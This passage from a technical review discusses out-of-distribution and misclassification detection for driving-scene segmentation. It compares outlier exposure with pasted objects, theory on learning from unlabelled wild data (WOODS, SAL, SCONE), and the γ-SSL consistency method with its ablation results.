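To test on real scenes, the team measured misclassification detection on the 1,000 WildDash images that the baseline had segmented worst. This selection makes the test hard, but it also biases the comparison against the baseline, since almost any other network should do somewhat better on images chosen for the baseline's failures. Even so, many of the schemes that had beaten the baseline on pasted objects did no better than it here.

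When the full method rejected the 40% of pixels with the highest uncertainty, the mIoU on the remaining 60% rose sharply. Other methods had to reject 70% to 80% of pixels to reach the same accuracy. Rejecting 40% of the scene is still a lot for a vehicle that has to keep moving, though these were the worst images available.

So a test on pasted objects can be badly misleading about performance on real roads. An engineer who had seen only the table above would have expected all six schemes to help.

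### What mattered in the later experiments

Williams repeated the work for the 2024 thesis with some changes. The labelled images came only from Cityscapes, and for most networks the uncertainty came from the ordinary softmax confidence instead of a second decoder. The tests covered all of the public WildDash images, along with the Oxford group's own images from London, the New Forest and Scotland. These are some of the AUROC scores for misclassification detection, where "blended" refers to a procedure like DomainMix:

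| Training | Cityscapes | London | New Forest | Scotland | WildDash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes only | 0.824 | 0.723 | 0.686 | 0.674 | 0.728 |
| Flat output, separate images | 0.827 | 0.738 | 0.653 | 0.587 | 0.713 |
| Flat output, blended | 0.874 | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.760 | 0.751 |
| Contrastive, blended, 10 ImageNet classes | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.726 | 0.736 | 0.775 |
| Contrastive, blended, 1,000 classes | 0.759 | 0.732 | 0.761 | 0.713 | 0.795 |
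| Contrastive, blended, 1,000 classes, mask | 0.745 | 0.758 | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.799 |

The simplest form of outlier exposure keeps known and unknown content in separate images. Trained this way, the network did worse than one trained without outliers in the New Forest, in Scotland and on WildDash. With blended images, the same loss beat the street-only network everywhere. How the images are combined seems to matter more than the choice of loss.

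The results for the contrastive loss are mixed. With the mask, it has the best scores in the table on WildDash and in the New Forest, but the flat-output loss with blending did better in London and Scotland. On Cityscapes, where the streets are familiar, the contrastive networks did worse than the network trained without outliers, which would be a regular problem for a car that drives mostly on familiar streets.

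The full method looks better on AUPR, which rises on WildDash from 0.712 for the street-only network to 0.872. However, part of that gain may reflect more accurate labels rather than better warnings.

To test whether diversity matters, Williams cut ImageNet down to 13,000 images in ten classes, including airliners, hummingbirds, Siamese cats and oxen. Without the mask, using the full thousand classes instead of ten raised the F0.5 score on WildDash from 0.761 to 0.801, and the share of pixels that were both accurate and certain from 0.370 to 0.432. AUPR improved on all four sets of unfamiliar images. AUROC improved only in the New Forest and on WildDash, and got slightly worse in London and Scotland.

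The figures support a weaker version of Williams's conclusion that diversity is important. On WildDash, ten classes were enough for about 70% of the AUROC gain achieved with 1,000 classes.

The thesis also concludes that unknown examples are more useful for training when they look similar to the known ones. Blending makes an ImageNet crop match its surroundings in colour, but a Siamese cat in the road still looks very different from a badly lit kerb. The Oxford group therefore replaced ImageNet with driving footage in its later work.

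### COCO objects on Cityscapes streets

Most other researchers in this area have kept to pasted objects, and the approach has done very well on their own benchmarks. They work on road-anomaly detection, a form of OoD detection that finds objects outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, such as lost cargo or an animal. They usually cut objects out of COCO, paste them into Cityscapes images, and fine-tune a segmentation network to give those pixels low class scores or a class of their own.

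The two dominant benchmarks are Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes the Static part of Fishyscapes as Cityscapes images with Pascal VOC objects overlaid on them. Another part, Lost & Found, contains small real objects on the road. SegmentMeIfYouCan uses only real photographs. Its anomaly track covers unknown objects anywhere in the scene, and its obstacle track has 327 images of objects lying on the road, some at night or in snow.

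The usual scores are AP and FPR95. FPR95 is the percentage of known pixels mistakenly flagged as unknown when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels. An FPR95 of 2% means 20,000 false alarms per million known pixels.

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) compiles results on the obstacle track. The six methods with the highest AP were all trained on stand-in unknowns. For one of these methods, RbA, adding the stand-in unknowns raised AP from 87.85 to 95.12 and cut FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08%. Softmax confidence had an AP of 15.72, and a deep ensemble had 1.06. These entries use different networks, so the gap between them and the top methods isn't entirely due to the stand-in unknowns.

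Their own experiment is a fairer comparison because it keeps the network design the same. They trained one segmentation network with COCO outliers and one without, both on top of DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder. With softmax entropy as the uncertainty measure, the outliers raised AP from 42.73 to 81.51 on the obstacle track and from 36.87 to 85.42 on LostAndFound, another set of real road obstacles. On LostAndFound, however, the network trained without outliers already reached 60.19 when the highest class score replaced entropy.

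*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) gives more recent figures. The table shows four of the methods compared in that paper. Each pair of numbers is AP, then FPR95 in percent.

| Method | Stand-in unknowns in training | Anomaly track | Obstacle track | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | No | 68.88 / 54.33 | 88.90 / 0.30 | 93.55 / 0.54 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Yes | 88.70 / 14.60 | 93.30 / 0.20 | 46.04 / 4.36 |
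| UNO | Yes | 96.33 / 1.98 | 93.20 / 0.20 | 74.80 / 2.70 |
| LARAD | Yes | 96.59 / 2.51 | 90.61 / 0.07 | 77.81 / 11.58 |

These are strong results on real photographs of real objects, so pasted objects clearly can teach a network something general. But they are not always necessary. PixOOD does not use them and scores far above the other three on Lost & Found, though it does badly on the anomaly track. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 93.12 on Lost & Found, almost level with PixOOD, by adding a large object detector to a method trained on outliers. Mu and colleagues object that such chains of large models are too slow for a car.

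LARAD reaches an AP of 97.97 on Fishyscapes Static and UNO reaches 95.80, but these results deserve less weight because both the test and training images are Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted on. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes the dominance of outlier-trained methods on Static to its synthetic images. Shoeb and colleagues left Static out of their survey for much the same reason.

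### What a network learns from a pasted object

A sofa pasted into a photo of a German street often has the wrong size, lighting and position. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) warns that a network may learn to look for these faults, which a real sofa on the street wouldn't have. The Oxford group blurred edges and matched colours for the same reason.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ClimaOoD*, tried to avoid the faults of crude pasting. They used an image generator to create street scenes in six kinds of weather and light, and to add 93 types of object, scaled to suit their distance from the camera. Training on these images raised RbA's AP from 78.27 to 81.32 on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 real photographs, and lowered its FPR95 from 3.97% to 3.52% on Lost & Found. These gains are small, which suggests that crude pasting was not limiting these methods very much.

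Mu and colleagues make a different criticism, arguing that a network trained on COCO objects learns to detect unfamiliar textures and so misses familiar objects in the wrong place. For example, it might miss a rubbish bin, which is harmless on the pavement but dangerous in the lane. They moved background objects from Cityscapes onto the road to make more than 6,000 new training images, and had people remove any that looked implausible.

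On RoadAnomaly, their network reached an AP of 89.38 with pasted COCO objects alone, 92.08 after they added a set of road anomalies based on KITTI, and 94.13 with the moved objects as well. The improvement fits their argument, but each step also adds training images, and they report no control that adds the same number of images with ordinary pasted objects. The finished network still flags distant mountains as anomalies because the street scenes it was trained on had no mountains.

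It is also unclear which outliers help training. *Neural Network Meta Classifier* (2024) sorted COCO images by how informative they were for training. Using the least informative 80% gave little or no improvement over using no outliers. This agrees with Williams's point that a large collection isn't enough if most of its images are too easy to distinguish from street scenes. Shoeb and colleagues note that few researchers have studied the choice of outliers, and worry that networks may overfit to the ones they train on.

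These benchmarks test OoD detection, so they also give no credit for catching errors on listed classes. If a network mistakes a snow-covered road for pavement and marks it as uncertain, that counts as a false alarm.

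## The case for training on uncurated driving footage

An alternative to pasting unrelated objects, such as sofas, into images of German streets is to film drives in unfamiliar places. The Oxford group makes four claims for this approach. Training on examples close to the known classes teaches a network a sharper boundary than training on obviously foreign ones. Street footage shows familiar, borderline and unknown things in the same image, as the vehicle will see them. Footage from the roads where the vehicle will be used matches the distribution shift it will meet there. The footage is also cheap because nobody has to label it.

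### What "uncurated" means

Researchers use "uncurated" in several ways. In *Fool Me Once*, Williams and colleagues called ImageNet "uncurated for OoD detection", meaning that nobody had checked which pixels fall outside the Cityscapes classes, although its makers had sorted the images into 1,000 classes. In 2024 Williams and colleagues applied the word to unlabelled driving footage. In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation of Urban Scenes via Cross-Modal Distillation*, Vobecky, Sivic and colleagues (2025) used it for raw camera images and laser distance measurements from cars. They trained a segmentation network on this data without manual labels.

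Uncurated footage here means driving images that nobody chose or labelled one by one. People still choose the region, the vehicle and the videos, so the footage is not a random sample of the world's roads.

The Oxford footage comes from the Sense-Assess-eXplain (SAX) project, which recorded drives in unusual and difficult surroundings. The group took about 100,000 unlabelled images from each of three regions. They chose videos loosely, to cover a range of surroundings within a region, and sampled four frames per second, so each region's images represent about seven hours of driving. They removed only images that were too close in time or place to the labelled test images.

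London is the region most like Cityscapes, but its road markings, buildings and signs look different. Conditions range from dry and overcast to dark with light rain. Bus stops, dogs and road works don't belong to any class.

The New Forest images show small towns and the countryside around them. Road edges are less distinct than in a city, terrain and vegetation are much more common, and pedestrians and traffic lights are rarer. Horses, cows and donkeys roam freely and often stand in or beside the road.

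The Highland images come from in and around the Ardverikie Estate, and many were taken on tracks away from public roads. The surface labelled "road" is often dirt or gravel, and the lochs don't belong to any class. In all three regions, the camera also differs from the one used for Cityscapes, which adds another distribution shift.

The group did curate the test images, picking more than 700 by hand across the three regions and labelling them by hand according to the Cityscapes rules. They deliberately included objects outside the 19 classes, and they count any of the 19 labels on such an object as an error. This makes the test demanding, but the images probably contain more strange objects than an ordinary drive on the same roads would.

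### Why near examples should teach more

By this argument, the most useful training example is unfamiliar enough to cause errors but not so odd that any network could easily detect it as unfamiliar. Before the Oxford work, other researchers tried to create such examples. One approach trained an image generator to produce pictures that resembled real training images but that a classifier labeled with low confidence. It worked only on small datasets.

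The group's ImageNet experiments support the idea indirectly. With the contrastive loss, blending raised the F0.5 score on WildDash to 0.801, from 0.670 with separate images and 0.634 with plain pasting, but hiding the edges of the pasted objects could alone explain the gain. None of these experiments compared objects by how closely they resemble the known classes, so they don't show that training on a gravel track helps more than training on a cat.

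Near examples also carry a risk. The closer an example is to a known class, the less clear it is that the network should assign it high uncertainty. A network trained to assign high uncertainty to gravel may start to do the same for worn asphalt.

### Everything in one image, with nothing marked

With ImageNet, the Oxford group had to build images that mixed known and unknown content. In the New Forest footage, a horse already stands on the road, at the right size and in natural light, with no pasted edge for a network to detect. Most of the pixels around it show road, vegetation or sky much like that in Cityscapes. A network can't single out the horse by judging the image as a whole, and the same is true when the vehicle is driving.

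The drawback is that nothing in the footage identifies the horse as unknown, and outlier exposure requires labels for the pixels to penalise. Treating all the footage as unknown, as was done with ImageNet, would train the network to be uncertain about ordinary roads and sky, while treating it all as known would train the network to be confident about the horse. Marking the pixels by hand would bring back the labelling work that the footage was meant to avoid.

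Williams and colleagues accept that uncurated footage is harder to use. Their method replaces the missing annotations with consistency, which is whether a pixel gets the same label in two altered versions of an image.

### What a detector can learn from an unmarked mixture

There is a body of theory on whether unmarked data can help at all. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, studied what they call wild data, the unlabelled images that a classifier meets once it is in use. They model it as a mixture:

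P_wild = (1 − π) P_known + π P_unknown

Here π is the share of unknown images. WOODS trains a detector to mark as many wild images as possible as unknown, within two limits. The detector may wrongly mark at most a share α of the labelled images, all of which are known, and the network's classification error must stay below a set level.

This works because the labelled images reveal how the detector treats known ones. Suppose it wrongly marks a share F of known images and correctly marks a share D of unknown ones. The share of wild images that it marks is then

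(1 − π) F + π D

Once F has reached its limit α, the detector can mark more wild images only by raising D. For example, suppose π is 10% and α is 5%. With F at 5%, a detector that catches no unknowns marks 4.5% of the wild images, and one that catches all of them marks 14.5%. Training can therefore favour the better detector even if no one has labelled any unknown images.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the case of two known classes. With high probability, the detector's error on unknown images exceeds the best achievable error by at most

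c (εₙ + εₘ) / π

where c is a constant, n is the number of labelled images and m the number of wild ones. The ε terms shrink as the numbers grow, but no faster than one over the square root. If unknowns become ten times rarer, keeping the same guarantee therefore takes at least a hundred times as many images, labelled ones included. A real detector may do better than its guarantee, but the formula shows why rare hazards are a problem.

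The guarantee also requires a network that isn't flexible enough to fit random labels, but ordinary deep networks can fit them. Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue that their training should limit this flexibility, but they don't prove it.

The main test of WOODS used CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and wild data in which 10% of the images came from another dataset. The score was the share of unknown images that the detector missed when it accepted 95% of the known ones. The papers call this FPR95, but the FPR95 of the road benchmarks swaps the roles of known and unknown. Averaged over five sources of unknowns, WOODS missed 11.5%, outlier exposure on the same mixture missed 18.9%, and the best method without wild data missed 59.6%.

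Rarer unknowns made the task harder, as the formula suggests. In a test with a broad collection of random pictures as the unknowns, WOODS missed 45.0% of them when they made up half of the wild data and 62.5% when they made up 5%.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose the training settings for WOODS using a set of known outliers, which someone with only raw footage would not have. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tested WOODS on photographs of plants, calls the method's assumption about data the most realistic of any in the study, but found WOODS considerably more sensitive to tuning than the earlier methods.

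#### Filtering out the unknowns first

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first pick likely unknown images from the unlabelled "wild" data, then train a classifier to separate them from the labelled images. To build the filter for the first step, they train another classifier on the labelled images. For each wild image, they compute the gradient, which describes how this classifier's parameters would have to change to fit its own predicted label better, and subtract the average gradient of the labelled images. Unknown images tend to produce large gradients in a shared direction, so the filter finds the direction in which the wild gradients are largest overall and selects the images whose gradients lie far along it.

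On the CIFAR-100 test, this method, SAL, missed 1.9% of unknowns, compared with 7.8% for the best version of WOODS. The filter was much less reliable than the final detector. When the unknowns were pictures of textures, it missed 17% of them on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, and 30% on CIFAR-100.

Du and colleagues proved that the filter's errors become small when the classifier does well on the known classes, the number of images is large relative to the number of parameters, and the wild data differ enough from the known data.

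That last condition is in tension with the claim that near examples are the most useful for training. They may well be, once somebody has marked them, but they are also the hardest to find in an unmarked mixture. For example, a filter is more likely to detect a horse than gravel that looks almost like asphalt.

Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, build the filter around the median gradient instead, which a few extreme images can't shift far. They report that it misses slightly fewer unknown images than WOODS, and they bound the share of known images it wrongly discards. For large datasets the bound is close to π/(1 − π), where π is the share of images that are unknown, or about 11% when π is 10%.

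This is weaker than it sounds, because the filter in the proof discards exactly as many images as there are unknowns and so could not exceed that share even if it chose at random. Evidence that this filter is accurate on known images therefore has to come from the experiments.

### Familiar things that look different

WOODS assumes that the known part of the wild data looks like the labelled images. On an unfamiliar road, much of it doesn't. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, illustrate the problem with a classifier trained on cars in sunshine, which later meets a car in snow and a deer. They add a third part to the mixture:

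P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) P_known + π_c P_shifted + π_s P_unknown

The car in snow belongs to the shifted part and should still get the label "car". But a detector trained to mark as many wild images as possible will tend to mark it along with the deer.

Bai and colleagues measured the damage on CIFAR-10, using noisy copies of its images as the shifted data and photographs of house numbers as the unknowns. They compared WOODS with their own method, SCONE. House numbers made up 10% of the wild data throughout.

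| Shifted share of wild data | WOODS: accuracy on shifted images | SCONE: accuracy on shifted images | WOODS: unknowns missed | SCONE: unknowns missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.4% | 76.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 73.7% | 78.3% | 1.5% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 65.6% | 80.7% | 2.2% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 52.8% | 84.7% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
| 90% | 52.8% | 86.2% | 1.8% | 13.7% |

A network trained without the wild data labelled 75.1% of the shifted images correctly. Once half of the wild data was shifted, a network trained on it with WOODS labelled far fewer of the shifted images correctly.

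SCONE addresses this by adding a margin. WOODS counts an image as known if its energy score is above zero. SCONE requires the labelled images to score well above zero, at least 10 in most of these runs, which moves the boundary away from them and leaves room for shifted images nearby. The table shows that the detector then misses more unknowns. In a larger test with 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy on shifted images rose from 44.5% to 65.3%, but the share of missed unknowns rose from 10.5% to 27.1%.

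Bai and colleagues support the margin with a proof for two classes. They assume that every shifted image has features within a distance δ of some labelled image of the same class, and that the difference between the two class scores changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the model classifies every labelled image correctly with an energy score above log 2 + Lδ/2, it also classifies the shifted images correctly. But in the simplified model used in the proof, every input has an energy score above zero and so counts as known. The proof therefore applies to recognising the car in snow, but not to detecting the deer.

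The closeness assumption is plausible for a London street, where a shifted car still looks much like a car in Cityscapes. It is less plausible for heather moorland and patches of grass. The mixture can also change during a drive, for example when fog comes in. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) extends the method to wild data that shifts over time.

Applying this to the SAX footage takes some care because the theory treats each image as an independent example of one kind. A single frame from the New Forest can contain all three kinds. Consecutive frames are a quarter of a second apart and show nearly the same scene, so 100,000 frames contain far fewer than 100,000 independent examples.

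Bai and colleagues also want a detector to accept every shifted car, whereas in misclassification detection the network must flag the shifted cars that it labels wrongly. The theory makes it credible that a detector can learn something from unmarked data, but it doesn't prove that a detector will learn from this footage.

### Footage from the roads ahead

The Oxford group expects a network to do especially well in the region where its footage was filmed, because the training images resemble those it processes in use. If developers can predict a particular shift, such as rain on their usual streets, they can film it. They can also film with the vehicle's own camera, which removes the shift caused by using a different camera.

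WOODS detected unknowns much better when those in its wild training data came from the same source as those in the test. With matching sources, it missed 11.5% of unknowns on average. When Katz-Samuels and colleagues trained it on the broad collection of random pictures instead, it missed 54.3%, not much better than the best method without wild data. For house numbers, the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 71.7%. These tests probably exaggerate the effect of a match, since photographs of house numbers resemble each other much more than road hazards do.

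The same numbers suggest that footage from one region may be less useful in another. Images of heather and lochs may do little to prepare a network for road works in London. Williams and colleagues train a separate network for each region and, in their main experiments, test it in that region, which is the most favourable arrangement. A vehicle that travels between regions would need to switch networks or use one trained on footage from all of them. Experiments are needed to measure how well the uncertainty estimates carry over from one region to another.

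Matching also assumes that the developers can foresee what a car will encounter. They can anticipate rain, but they can't film a type of vehicle that nobody has built yet.

### Cheap to collect, but short on rare events

Williams and colleagues argue that collecting footage takes only a robot and conditions that exist somewhere in the real world. They are clearly right about the effort needed to get training data. Seven hours of driving yields 100,000 images, which would take 150,000 hours to label at the Cityscapes rate of 1.5 hours each.

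Checking the result takes more work. Without labelled images from the new region, nobody can measure how good the network's warnings are there. Labelling 700 test images at the Cityscapes rate would take more than 1,000 hours. Faster labelling tools would reduce that, but each new region still needs some labelled images before anyone can trust the network there.

Seven hours of footage is also unlikely to contain any particular rare hazard. If a hazard turns up once in every 100 hours of driving on average, there is only about a 7% chance that it appears in the footage. If it does appear and stays in view for five seconds, it fills 20 nearly identical frames out of 100,000. Uncurated footage is therefore a good source of things that are unfamiliar to the network but common in the region, such as New Forest ponies, but not of rare hazards such as lost cargo. An engineer can paste in as many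 rare objects as the training needs, so there is a good case for using both methods.

A company with many vehicles could avoid some of this by recording more footage. A thousand cars driving seven hours each would encounter the once-in-100-hours hazard about 70 times. The company would then have to find those 70 moments in 7,000 hours of video, or the hazard would be just as rare in the training data as before. The cars could do this automatically by saving only the clips in which the driver braked hard or the network's uncertainty was high.

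Selection of this kind would raise the share of unknowns, which should help according to the WOODS formula, but it is also a form of curation. A selection rule based on the network's own uncertainty would miss its confident mistakes, which training on the footage is supposed to correct. A rule based on braking would catch some of those mistakes, but only where the driver noticed the danger and reacted.

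## Learning from agreement between two views of the same scene

γ-SSL, the Oxford group's 2024 method for learning from unlabelled footage, uses semi-supervised learning (SSL), which combines labelled and unlabelled training images. Williams and colleagues assume that a pixel's predicted class is probably right if it stays the same in two altered versions of an image, and probably wrong if it changes.

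The idea comes from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns, without labels, to produce similar features for two altered versions of a photograph. Researchers test these features by freezing the network and using labels to train a single extra layer on top. The resulting classifiers do very well on ImageNet, so agreement can evidently replace labels for much of the training. Williams reasoned that if agreement can help a network make fewer errors, disagreement might help it find the errors that remain. The ImageNet results support this only indirectly, because they show that training for agreement produces good features, not that any particular pair of matching labels is correct.

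### Prototypes and a score for "none of these"

γ-SSL starts from an ordinary segmentation network with a small encoder. For each position in the image, the encoder produces a feature vector of 256 numbers. A small projection network turns this into another vector of 256 numbers, z, scaled to length 1.

Each class has a prototype, the normalised average of these vectors over the pixels that annotators gave that class in the Cityscapes images:

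pₖ = (sum of z over labelled pixels of class k) / (length of that sum)

A new pixel's score for class k is the cosine similarity z · pₖ, which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The features change throughout training, so the method recomputes the prototypes at every step from a batch of 12 labelled images. If a class is missing from the batch, the method keeps using that class's most recent prototype. This matters when the batches are small. With only two images per batch, the best F0.5 score in London fell from 0.893 to 0.882 with the saved prototypes and to 0.827 without them. After training, the method computes the prototypes from all the labelled images.

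The threshold γ enters as a twentieth score, alongside those of the 19 classes, and stands for "none of the known classes". The softmax divides every score by a temperature of 0.07, which exaggerates the differences between them:

P(class k) = exp(sₖ/0.07) / [exp(s₁/0.07) + … + exp(s₁₉/0.07) + exp(γ/0.07)]

Suppose γ is 0.6. A pixel with a similarity of 0.8 to road, 0.5 to pavement and far less to everything else gets a probability of about 93% for road and 5% for "none". A pixel on a horse, with a similarity of 0.5 to car and 0.4 to terrain, gets about 77% for "none". Because γ is fixed, lowering all the class scores equally raises the probability of "none", whereas it wouldn't change the probabilities in an ordinary softmax over the classes.

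A pixel is certain if the cosine similarity between its feature and the closest prototype is above γ. Each prototype therefore has a cone of directions around it, about 53 degrees from axis to edge when γ is 0.6, and a pixel is uncertain if its feature lies outside every cone.

### Making and comparing the two views

The method takes a random crop from an unlabelled image and makes two views of it. One view keeps the whole crop, while the other enlarges a smaller region of it to the same size, so it shows the same objects with much less of their surroundings. Each view also gets its own random colour change.

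Both views pass through the same encoder. One then goes through an ordinary segmentation head, a final layer trained on the Cityscapes labels, while the other goes through the projection network and gets its labels from the prototypes. The method cuts the smaller region out of the whole crop's output and enlarges it so that the two sets of labels line up pixel by pixel.

The consistency mask is 1 where the two routes give a pixel the same class and 0 where they don't. It compares only the 19 known classes, so it doesn't depend on γ.

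### Setting γ from the share of consistent pixels

The consistency mask needs two views, but a car should be able to estimate uncertainty from one image in one pass. The method therefore uses the mask to set the threshold γ. It measures the share of consistent pixels in the batch and chooses γ so that the same share of pixels counts as certain. It sorts the pixels from lowest to highest by their maximum similarity to any prototype, skips as many as there are inconsistent pixels, and sets γ to the next pixel's similarity.

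Here is an invented batch of ten pixels, three of them inconsistent:

| What the pixel shows | Label from the head | Label from the prototypes | Highest similarity | Consistent | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | road | road | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| Road | road | road | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| Sky | sky | sky | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| Building | building | building | 0.86 | yes | yes |
| Car | car | car | 0.81 | yes | yes |
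| Tree | vegetation | vegetation | 0.74 | yes | yes |
| Pavement | pavement | road | 0.70 | no | yes |
| Horse | car | car | 0.58 | yes | no |
| Gravel | road | terrain | 0.52 | no | no |
| Heather | vegetation | terrain | 0.47 | no | no |

Three pixels are inconsistent, so γ is set to the fourth-lowest similarity, 0.70, which leaves three pixels below it. The seven certain pixels are not all the same as the seven consistent ones, because the pavement pixel is certain although its label changed, and the horse pixel is uncertain although its label stayed the same.

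The mismatch is harmful on the pavement, which the prototypes label as road with high confidence. It helps on the horse, because both views give the same wrong class and only the low similarity to the prototypes indicates the error. Matching the shares therefore requires a weaker assumption than the original one. The average consistency of a batch must be close to its average accuracy, and similarity to the prototypes must rank the pixels in roughly the right order.

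γ has to be strict early in training. If it lets in too many pixels, the network can learn to give the same wrong class in both views. Consistency then rises, which loosens γ and lets in still more wrong pixels. Williams warns that this is hard to undo, because the loss falls all the while.

An initial training stage reduces this risk. The network first trains on the labelled images and with a loss that spreads out its features (described below). After this stage, the head has learned the classes, but the projection network has only learned to keep features apart, so the two routes often disagree. Low consistency makes γ high, so only the pixels closest to a prototype count as certain. As the routes come to agree, γ falls and more pixels count as certain. Williams suggests that starting with few certain pixels is perhaps why the procedure works.

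### How the loss separates certain and uncertain pixels

The network then trains to make the two views agree, but only on certain pixels. If Mᵢ is 1 for a certain pixel and 0 for an uncertain one, the consistency loss is

L_c = Σᵢ Mᵢ H(p′ᵢ, pᵢ) / Σᵢ Mᵢ

where H(p′, p) = −Σₖ p′ₖ log pₖ

Here p′ holds the probabilities from the segmentation head and p those from the prototypes. H is the cross-entropy, which is low when both give a probability close to 100% for the same class.

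The head's probabilities are usually sharp because it was trained on labels with the ordinary loss. To match them, the other route must move a pixel's feature closer to one prototype and away from the rest. Suppose the head gives road a probability close to 1 for a pixel whose feature has a similarity of 0.7 to the road prototype and 0.6 to the pavement prototype. If we ignore the other classes, the prototypes give road a probability of 81%, and the loss is 0.21. If training moves the similarities to 0.9 and 0.4, the probability of road rises to 99.9%, and the loss falls below 0.001.

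Uncertain pixels have no such pull towards a prototype. During training, the certain features gather around the prototypes while the uncertain ones remain farther away, so a single threshold separates the two groups more cleanly. The separation is imperfect because all pixels share one encoder, so changes that move the certain features also move the uncertain ones.

The design resembles an older technique called learned loss attenuation. A network that predicts a quantity also predicts a variance σ² for it, and trains on

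error² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

A large variance shrinks the first term, so the network can reduce the loss on a bad prediction by marking it as unreliable. The second term penalizes large variances, which stops the network from doing this everywhere. γ-SSL has no such penalty, but the matched shares have a similar effect, because most pixels have to be certain as long as the two views agree on most pixels.

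### Feature collapse

The easiest way for a network to give consistent labels is to ignore the image. If it labels every pixel of the footage as road, the two views always agree. The consistency loss is then close to zero and every pixel counts as certain, even though nearly all the labels are wrong. Researchers call this feature collapse, because the features of different things end up near one or a few prototypes. The Cityscapes labels don't prevent it, since a network can label Cityscapes correctly and still label everything in the Highland footage as road.

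γ-SSL has two extra losses against collapse. One spreads out the features of the unlabelled images. For n features, it is

L_u = (1/n) Σ exp(−2 ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²), summed over all pairs i ≠ j

Two identical features add 1 to the sum, two at right angles add 0.018, and two opposite ones add 0.0003. The loss therefore falls as features move apart, which limits how many can cluster around a prototype. Comparing every pair takes a lot of memory, so the method first averages the features over four-by-four blocks of positions, which cuts the number of pairs by a factor of about 256.

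Spreading the features is not enough, because the prototypes can move too. Williams observed a failure in which the prototypes bunched together and most of the features gathered on top of them, with a small uncertain group far away on the other side. The large distance between the groups kept the spreading loss low. The other loss therefore pushes each prototype away from its nearest neighbour:

L_p = (1/K) Σₖ max (pₖ · pⱼ), with the maximum taken over j ≠ k

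If three prototypes have pairwise similarities of 0.31, 0.23 and 0.56, their similarities to their nearest neighbours are 0.31, 0.56 and 0.56. The loss is the average of these last three values, 0.48.

The remaining safeguard is that the two routes differ. If the encoder collapsed, they would agree only if the head and the projection network with its prototypes turned the same useless features into the same labels. The consistency loss doesn't adjust the head, which trains only on Cityscapes labels. It doesn't adjust the prototypes directly either, but they shift whenever the encoder changes, so the loss can still affect them indirectly. Williams and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation for why they saw no collapse, not as proof that it can't happen.

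### Removing one part at a time

Williams and colleagues trained versions of the network with one part removed or replaced to find out which parts matter. The table gives the AUROC for misclassification detection in each region. The last column gives p(a,c), the share of pixels that are both accurate and certain, for London at the threshold with the best F0.5 score.

| Training | London | New Forest | Scotland | p(a,c), London |
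|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full γ-SSL | 0.895 | 0.880 | 0.776 | 0.548 |
| Labelled images only | 0.803 | 0.774 | 0.720 | 0.380 |
| No certainty mask | 0.805 | 0.761 | 0.711 | 0.492 |
| No spreading losses | 0.815 | 0.827 | 0.720 | 0.507 |
| Dropout instead of altered views | 0.776 | 0.810 | 0.705 | 0.518 |
| Segmentation heads on both routes | 0.851 | 0.598 | 0.622 | 0.219 |
| Prototypes on both routes | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.621 | 0.088 |

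The network trained only on labelled images is a useful baseline because it also measures uncertainty by similarity to prototypes but has no consistency training. Without the certainty mask, the consistency loss covers every pixel, as in ordinary semi-supervised learning. The AUROC is then about the same as the baseline's, although the network produces more usable labels in London. Consistency training therefore seems to improve the labels on its own, but to improve the uncertainty estimates only when the mask is used.

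The spreading losses are nearly as important. Without them, the network lost most or all of its AUROC gain over the reference in London and Scotland and about half of it in the New Forest, although it did not collapse completely.

In the dropout version, the two sets of labels differ because of dropout instead of changes to the image. This version did worse than the full method everywhere, and worse than the reference on AUROC in London and Scotland. Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that uncertainty caused by distribution shift is easier to find by changing the image than by changing the network.

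When both routes had the same design, training nearly always collapsed. The networks gave every image the same pattern of one or two classes, usually including road. The group struck out the detection accuracy in Scotland for the version with prototypes on both routes. The thesis says that only this version, in the New Forest, escaped collapse. But it returned almost no usable labels there, and the scores suggest that the exception was the version with two heads.

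That version also had an AUROC of 0.851 in London, the best of any altered network, but it gave accurate and certain labels to only 22% of pixels.

The team reports one score for each version, so small differences in the table mean little. But in every region, the full method leads by at least 0.05 over every other version that did not collapse, which is harder to attribute to chance.

They tried two further changes in London only. One replaced the binary mask with a continuous weight, based on softmax confidence and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The best F0.5 score fell from 0.893 to 0.862, and labelling accuracy fell from 0.70 to 0.58. A continuous weight still pulls the features of uncertain pixels towards the nearest prototype, which may be the wrong one.

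The other change gave each class its own threshold, chosen so that its share of certain pixels matched its share of consistent ones. Traffic signs vary far more in appearance than road does, so they might need a wider cone. However, F0.5 fell to 0.772 and accuracy to 0.65. Williams and colleagues don't explain the result. One possible cause is that a class the network wrongly but consistently assigns gets a lenient threshold, whereas a shared threshold also reflects disagreements in the rest of the batch. Rare classes also have few pixels in a batch, so their measured consistency is noisy.

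### When agreement is misleading

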